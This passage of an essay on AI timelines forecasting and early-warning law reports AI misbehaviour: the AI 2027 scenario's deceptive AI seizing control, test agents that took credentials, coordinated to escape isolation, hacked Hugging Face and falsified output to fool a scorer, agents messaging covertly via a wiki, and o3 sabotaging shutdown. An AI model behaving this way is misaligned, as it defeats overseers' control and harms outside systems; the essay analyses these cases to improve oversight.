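Anthropic also tests for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. This is closer to the threshold itself, but a doubling takes time to detect. Suppose the time horizon had been doubling every four months and began to double every two. After four months it would be twice as high as on the old trend, a difference no larger than the uncertainty if measurements are uncertain by a factor of two. After eight months it would be four times as high as on the old trend, and would have grown 16-fold. The extra speed could also come from more computing power or more staff,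 so someone would still have to show that AI had caused it.

Outsiders can check part of this through the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In April 2026, METR classified the improvements by whether humans or AI agents had contributed them. The record times are public, but methods that work on a small model may not work on a frontier model.

### Has a self-sustaining loop begun?

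Automated research could work like the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement r times as large. Then r corresponds to k in the pile. If r is 0.5, the loop doubles the effect of human researchers' work, and at 1 or above, improvements continue without further human contribution. Better AI raises r, but r falls as researchers use up the easier ideas.

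*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies a more detailed version of this question. In its model, advances in one field help research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point where growth in the model becomes infinite. The simulation assumes this much automation, so it isn't evidence that the automation is near.

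*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that friction will keep the loop from running away. It argues that as a company adds more computing power and more agents, more of their work is repetition or waste, so progress looks closer to linear than exponential. In other words, r falls as the effort grows. This is a reasonable guess about any large organisation, but the time horizon has so far grown exponentially, and faster in recent years.

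Some of the disagreement comes from terminology. METR (2026) notes that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently. METR's post introduces an economics paper by its own Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, which uses several simple models to explore how AI may accelerate AI research. A company whose models write most of its code has a feedback loop by any definition. Claiming that the loop is self-sustaining goes much further, and neither Cunningham's group nor the writer Ramez Naam sees evidence of that yet. Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement.

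Flat results on real research are better evidence than high scores on tidy tasks. But the absence of a self-sustaining loop is weak evidence about how close one is. The loop's total effect would rise slowly until r was close to 1, like the neutron count in Fermi's pile, and nobody has a measurement that shows the remaining distance as Fermi's inverse plot did. Progress could also become several times faster while r was still below 1, so the dangerous threshold may come before the loop can sustain itself.

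### Discounting a company's own figures

A warning is useful evidence only if it is more likely when the threshold is near than when it isn't. Imagine an official who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the threshold is less than a year away. An independent test gives alarming results 80 percent of the time if that is true and 20 percent of the time if it is not (all invented figures). After an alarming result, the official's estimate should rise to

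(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

Now suppose a company designs and scores the test itself, and impressive figures help it attract investors. If its results would look alarming 60 percent of the time even with the threshold far away, the same result raises the estimate only to about 13 percent. A company that wants to avoid costly precautions has the opposite incentive, so its reassuring figures deserve less trust. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its index. That makes frequent measurement cheap, but the models could share a bias that outsiders cannot check.

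Saturation weakens a warning even when the tester is independent. METR could report "at least 16 hours" for a model with a true horizon of 20 hours or of 200, so a tenfold advance might not change the published result. Companies have better evidence about their newest models, but outsiders who use it have to rely on the companies' own figures, which are the ones they most need to check.

This would matter greatly in a coordinated pause. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for several leading labs in different countries to slow down or stop together. An index that one company calculates with its own models would give its rivals little reason to stop.

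## The AI 2027 scenario and rival forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, to describe month by month how AI might take over its own development. The team published it in April 2025 with enough dates and figures for readers to check it as time passed. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project to produce such work. According to the AI Futures Project, the team drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people.

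In the story, OpenBrain's AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025, and the company concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In 2026 its models automate much of its coding, and China merges its AI projects. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's best models. By March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes the best programmers, and by September it has one that outdoes the best AI researchers. Staff then find evidence that this AI is deceiving them and has goals of its own. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing China, and AI takes control and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a few people with enormous power.

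### How likely the authors thought it was

Kokotajlo and his co-authors called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, a phrase that does not specify a probability. In the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thinks specific hypotheses are useful even when a particular one is unlikely. Readers prone to the conjunction fallacy may instead judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one.

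*AI 2027* gives probabilities for milestones but not for the scenario as a whole. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but his median had moved later by the time they published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028". Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes the AI 2027 scenario as its authors' modal forecast, meaning the most likely course of events. The mode can come well before the median. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a milestone has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the milestone has an 80 percent chance of not arriving that year, and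 the median is after 2029.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The team based its dates on a model that estimated the arrival of a superhuman coder in two ways. One method extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they reached a length at which the team thought AI could do a top programmer's whole job. The other started from the date when AI would master a set of machine-learning tests, and added time for each remaining gap between the tests and real work. A second model covered progress after the superhuman coder. As an example with invented figures, if a step would take human researchers ten years and AI makes research 20 times as fast, the step takes six months. At that speed, decades of ordinary progress can fit into a year or two.

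In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique. One of its main targets was an assumption to which the model gave substantial weight, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

If D is six months, ten doublings take about 39 months, compared with 60 at a constant rate. Twenty doublings take about 53 months, so an AI that starts with a horizon a thousand times shorter reaches the goal only 14 months later. The horizon becomes infinite after 60 months. A curve like this produces an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today. Titotal also pointed out that a graph the team shared did not match the model, and the team later acknowledged the error.

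Lifland accepted several of these points and revised the model, but he still defended faster doublings. Planning and correcting mistakes are useful in tasks of every length, so an AI that can handle month-long tasks may not need to learn much more to handle year-long ones. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

By August 2026 the team saw "huge weaknesses" in their own method of extrapolating time horizons (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They write that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to automated coding, and that people's strong disagreement about how much the trend will speed up can lead to very different dates. They added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes programmers).

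Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, an uplift of 2, and that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. He thought a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI once uplift reached 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts that point in May 2028. The starting figure is uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by about a year.

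All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project took as a somewhat encouraging sign. This agreement is weak evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### AI as a normal technology

Later in April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rival account, "AI as Normal Technology". They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them, and they expect the later stages to be slow. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people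 to stay in control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

The AI Futures Project replied in July with a post called "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", which argued that people were already adopting AI unusually fast. But AI 2027 doesn't depend much on fast adoption, because its intelligence explosion happens inside one company, which doesn't need hospitals or banks to change anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger reply is that AI also needs real-world experience to improve, and that a company can't get all of it from its own computers.

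In November 2025, members of both camps published a list of points they agreed on. They expected AI to remain a normal technology until someone builds AGI in a strong sense, and thought such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. They therefore disagree mainly about whether and when anyone will build one.

So far each account has some support. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, which fits the normal-technology account. Revenue and progress in mathematics have been closer to AI 2027's forecasts, or ahead of them.

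### Grading the scenario

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team compared how fast each quantity had moved with how fast the scenario said it would. A grade of 100 percent means that reality kept pace. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rising 13 points by mid-2025. It rose 2.5 points, about a fifth as much. These are some of the predictions, with the last two outcomes taken from the August update and from Todd:

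| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lag of the best Chinese models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

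The team put overall progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions would have given 75 percent, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the team considers less important.

Some grades also depend on what counts as the prediction. METR's time horizon at 80 percent success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph. The grade for how much AI speeds up research was especially low. Lifland told a critic at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speedup at the *start* of the scenario.

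The August 2026 update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used 75 percent as a single figure. The team dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 computing predictions, so the two grades are not directly comparable, and part of the change may come from the choice of questions.

The scenario has AI automating coding about 21 months after publication and reaching superintelligence after about 32. If progress stays at 65 percent of that pace, automating coding takes 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and superintelligence takes 32 / 0.65 ≈ 49, so the period between them runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. In February the team expected slower growth in computing power and staff, and adjusting for that gave a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

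In autumn 2025, the outside review *Checking in on AI-2027* found that reality was about one month behind the scenario, a more favourable assessment than the scenario's authors gave. However, it noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify.

The averages also leave out parts of the scenario that can't be measured as a pace. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges its AI projects in mid-2026, which the team admits hasn't happened. By then the fictional company OpenBrain can keep out organised criminals and disgruntled employees, but the team thinks the real companies can't secure themselves even against their own AI agents.

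The most dangerous steps, in which AI deceives its developers and takes control, have no grade. A reader commenting on the February post observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model was "aligned" until something goes wrong. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence that AI agents will act against their developers' wishes, but those agents were trying to pass a test, which is very different from planning to take over. The scenario's early steps mostly extend trends visible in 2025, so a good grade for those is weak evidence about steps that depend on something new.

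### The revision of November 2026

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The biggest change came in November, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the central estimate as about 1.9 times. If 80 percent of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress

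1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent.

All the forecasters in the update now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

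The METR report is a good reason to bring the dates forward, but the new dates are uncertain. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warn of possible errors. They tried to find out why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. They kept using it but discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. Because the model's predictions for the present were so far off, its forecasts for the next few months may be unreliable even after this correction. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

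In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 not far below 50 percent. He thinks people who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing. But METR's outside check is stronger evidence than the companies' own claims. Its main weakness is that Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind it, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks.

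Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 predicts. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published equally detailed figures. He and METR could both be right, because they cover different companies and use different measures. Figures from Anthropic on real tasks would show whether its faster progress extends to them.

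The press gave a simpler account. According to the headline of *'I was seriously wrong'*, a Defense One report (Croxton, 2026), superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That wording would be true whether the probability was 5 percent or 60 percent.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The AI Futures Project has a small team of forecasters who work closely together. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a three-year survey of a much larger group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

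Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey round published in June. The survey defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens before 2100, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

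The condition makes a difference. If there is an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only about 40 percent. The year by which AGI becomes more likely than not must be later. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

Wording has caused trouble for the panel before. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its first report, which had treated people's predictions of how the panel would later judge the outcome as probabilities of the outcome itself. In July 2026, Metaculus, a public forecasting site that uses a different definition, listed October 2032 as its date for the first general AI system.

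All three groups also forecast METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which stood at 1.5 hours in the survey:

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April, around the time the panel was answering. The experts' two answers also imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling about every seven months. Reaching 8 hours would then take only 1.2 more doublings, but they allowed at least three more years for it. They may have expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, but more likely many of them didn't compare the two answers.

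### How the forecasts have scored

Todd, who sits on the expert panel, checked its forecasts and others against the past 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94 percent by September. He thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months usually took six to 18.

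The largest error concerned mathematics. In the latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, but mathematicians have not finished checking it.

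Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some interest in finding that others were too cautious. Forecasters haven't always been too cautious, though. Respondents to a survey about 2025 predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 88 percent, but the best was 81. However, they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Most forecasters were right that the wider economy would change little by now.

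In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to human survival, as well as nearer events. In 2025 it scored the answers that could be checked. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 percent, and AI experts about 25 percent. Superforecasters had put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and AI experts at 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

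An advance in reasoning improves several scores at once, so these few questions amount to fewer than four separate tests. Still, the record gives some reason to prefer AI experts' forecasts to superforecasters' when the two groups disagree about the next few years of AI. Across all subjects in the tournament, neither group was clearly more accurate.

### From near questions to remote ones

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. When the institute later scored the short-term questions, it found little or no relation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters also disagree about that risk, so their short-term record can't settle the question.

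One reason is that people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect fast progress on tests and still expect human-level AI to be far off, because they think the tests are weak evidence of how close it is. High scores therefore won't prove that person's forecast of human-level AI wrong.

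Suppose an official gives AI 2027's account of the next few years a 20 percent chance and the normal-technology account 80 percent, and the results so far were twice as likely if AI 2027's account is right (all figures are invented). The odds for AI 2027's account rise from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises its probability to 33 percent. But if the same results were equally likely whether or not a later AI would deceive its developers, they give the official no reason to change the estimated chance of deception.

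Long-range forecasts can also fail because one input is wrong. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Ajeya Cotra's influential older forecasting model. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and what computing would cost, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Someone who had checked only her spending forecasts would have been too confident in her dates.

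According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier they were much worse at conditional questions, such as how the result would affect the economy, and researchers don't yet know how much they have improved since. Conditional questions matter most for deciding on precautions, but they are hard to score because many of the conditions never come true.

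Forecasters can make their disagreements about the distant future easier to test by naming earlier events on which they also differ. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and that "nothing particularly scary" will have happened. Many people would say that the attack on Hugging Face has already disproved the second prediction, but the sceptic could reply that it wasn't scary enough. A prediction that fewer than half of Anthropic's research tasks will run without human help by that date would be much harder to argue about afterwards.

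## Bodies and laws meant to raise the alarm about AI

Forecasters can publish the date when they expect AI to pass a dangerous threshold, but nobody has to act on it. Several new laws, however, require reports of danger and give officials the power to respond. The European Union has also appointed 60 independent experts who can vote to send a formal warning about an AI model. As of December 2026, there is no public record that they have sent one.

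The useful questions about each arrangement are what information reaches the people in charge, who may raise the alarm, what evidence they need to do so, who must respond, and whether anyone has used it.

### Counting computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it has equivalent abilities or impact. Under Article 52, a developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

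Developers plan their computing in advance, so this notice can arrive before training ends. But it reveals little about how dangerous the model is. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each do 500 trillion useful operations a second (invented figures). It passes the threshold after

10²⁵ / (100,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 200,000 seconds,

or a little over two days. Frontier models train for much longer than that, so they all pass, and the notice can't distinguish a model that could break into a company from one that couldn't. It mainly identifies the developers who owe the Commission further information, including reports of serious incidents.

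### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nearly all of these are harms that have already happened, so a developer might not have to report a model that tried and failed to break into a power station.

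Incidents in the summer of 2026 tested this duty. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their hacking incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed a formal report on the Hugging Face attack. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed none on two other cases, which outside researchers revealed.

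In one of these, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. In the other case, agents used a German wiki for developers as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) gives the researchers' count of 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. It also quotes a Commission spokesman confirming that OpenAI had sent an incident report. This seems to contradict Euractiv, but the spokesman may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

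A definition based on harm excludes the cases that would give the most lead time. The edits to the wiki did little harm, but they began two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A report in May could have led someone to ask why OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages on someone else's website.

It's also unclear whether the law covers testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better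 argument for not reporting the attack. Such a gap would be unfortunate because the first model to cross a new threshold will usually be unreleased.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after gaining enforcement powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Constantin relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models.

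### Sixty experts and a vote

The Act's most deliberate warning mechanism is the "qualified alert" in Article 90. The Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 experts who can't work for AI developers, may send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. This low standard suits an early warning because the panel doesn't have to wait for proof or harm.

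European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. If the panel needs a company's documents, the member leading the work can ask the AI Office to request them, with the backing of at least a third of the panel (20 of 60). The AI Office has two weeks to decide and may refuse.
2. A majority of the panel (31 of 60) must vote for the alert, which has to give the relevant facts and the reasons for concern.
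3. The AI Office has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
4. If the AI Office acts, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model or require the developer to reduce the risk.

Suppose the company takes three weeks to send its documents and the panel two weeks to study them and vote (invented figures). With the two-week limits in steps 1 and 3, the procedure takes nine weeks. If the panel had begun when it was appointed on 1 June 2026, the AI Office would have decided on 3 August, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A panel that already had the evidence could have skipped the request and received a decision by 29 June.

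The rules also make it hard for members to judge the evidence. Only the member leading the work and the contributors (normally two) may see documents obtained through a request, so most of the 31 who vote for an alert would have to trust their colleagues' account. The regulation provides pay for tasks the AI Office requests, but not for alerts members prepare on their own initiative. Lack of expertise is less of a problem, since the list in Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* includes Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2024 paper on risk thresholds.

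The Commission had intended to rely on these alerts from August 2025, a year before it gained its enforcement powers, according to Bertuzzi (2025). But it didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months nobody could have sent one. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The regulation doesn't specifically require anyone to publish alerts, so the panel may have sent one confidentially.

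Even so, the panel improves on the genome-editing panel that a commission proposed in 2020 but no government created. The newer panel can start an inquiry without the developer's consent, and someone has to answer it by a deadline.

### California, New York and the White House

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The law requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

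On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff found agents using a message board during the test that led to the attack. If the discovery had counted as an incident, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. A 15-day limit would have let OpenAI wait until 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

California's definition probably wouldn't have covered the discovery. Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that most of the definition's categories require harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, doesn't count until someone is harmed as a result. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. California does require large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries could reveal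 danger before a model is released.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who can start it | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU computation notice | 10^25 operations reached or expected | Developer | Unclear |
| EU incident report | Mostly serious harm | Developer | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack |
| EU qualified alert | Reason to suspect a risk | 31 of 60 experts | None made public |
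| California incident report | Mostly harm, or deceiving the developer | Developer or member of the public | Unclear |
| New York incident report | A safety incident, within 72 hours | Developer | Not yet in force |

Illinois has turned to audits of AI developers. An auditor can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not report, but may find them late. If audits happen once a year and a problem is equally likely to begin at any time, it will exist for six months on average before the next audit.

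On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These could improve safety inside a company, but the accord isn't legally enforceable, so nobody can compel a company to act on its auditor's findings.

### How nuclear regulators do it

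Operators of American nuclear power stations agree beforehand on the instrument readings and other conditions that place an event in one of four classes, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency", so they don't have to decide during an emergency what counts as one. Once the evidence is available, they have 15 minutes to declare the class and another 15 to notify state and local authorities, which have plans ready.

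Regulators also quantify near misses. For each serious fault at a nuclear plant, even if nobody was hurt, analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate the probability that it would have led to reactor core damage. They record the fault as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

AI developers could copy the first practice more easily than the second. They can decide in advance to stop a test if an agent reaches the internet from a closed environment or uses a password nobody gave it. Estimating how close an incident came to disaster is much harder without a detailed model of how failures combine. Nuclear engineers can list a reactor's pumps and valves and draw on decades of failure records, but nobody has a comparable list of what 1,200 agents might do.

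The nuclear rules also came after accidents. The United States greatly expanded its emergency planning after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. An international convention on early notification followed the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

### Warning levels for loss of control

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning, in which analysts list what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving fuel or cancelling soldiers' leave, and then watch for those signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, applies the method to the danger that people will no longer be able to prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does.

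They call a behaviour that would suggest danger an indicator, and a documented case of it an indication. Their seven indicators are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's
- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
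- drifting away from safe behaviour after release

In 79 of 100 runs of a shutdown experiment, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the mechanism meant to stop it. The "wrong goal" indicator is easiest to see in a simple video game. An AI trained on levels where a coin was always at the far right learned to go right. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the AI ignored it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then define six levels, which in shortened form are:

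| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same indicator |
| 3 | Similar incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

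They take no position on the current level, but their evidence seems to put it at 2 or higher. For example, they cite several studies that found deception.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents took credentials that nobody had given them, coordinated to get around their isolation, and in some cases falsified output to deceive the scorer. The incident shows three indicators and the victim lost data, so one analyst could call it Level 4. Another could choose Level 3, arguing that Level 4 also requires widespread incidents. A third might point out that the agents were in a controlled test, which fits Level 1, although the systems they broke into were real. Level 5 doesn't fit, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents.

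Since the same facts support such different levels, someone would have to decide which criteria are sufficient. The scale also has no cutoff for old incidents, so an official might never be able to lower the level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge the more serious problem that by Level 4 the dangerous systems may already be widely used and act too fast for people to stop them.

Their scale is modeled partly on Britain's terrorism threat scale, where "severe" means that an attack is highly likely. But their own levels describe only what people have already observed. Each time the institute assessed the evidence, it could also ask forecasters for the probability of reaching Level 5 within a year.

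### A weekly council

Jen Easterly, who led the American cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed in August 2026 that the federal government convene an AI risks council every week. Her article ran in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of foreign models.

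Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against the most plausible scenarios, what remains unknown, and steps to reduce the risk. It would go to one White House official with the authority to order more tests, organise an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law. CISA had already persuaded competing technology companies to share information about threats, though she calls that effort imperfect.

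The council would address a failure that was obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. Szilard would also have benefited in 1939 from knowing which official had to answer him. A council could also consider weak signals, such as the edits to the German wiki, that wouldn't meet any law's definition of an incident.

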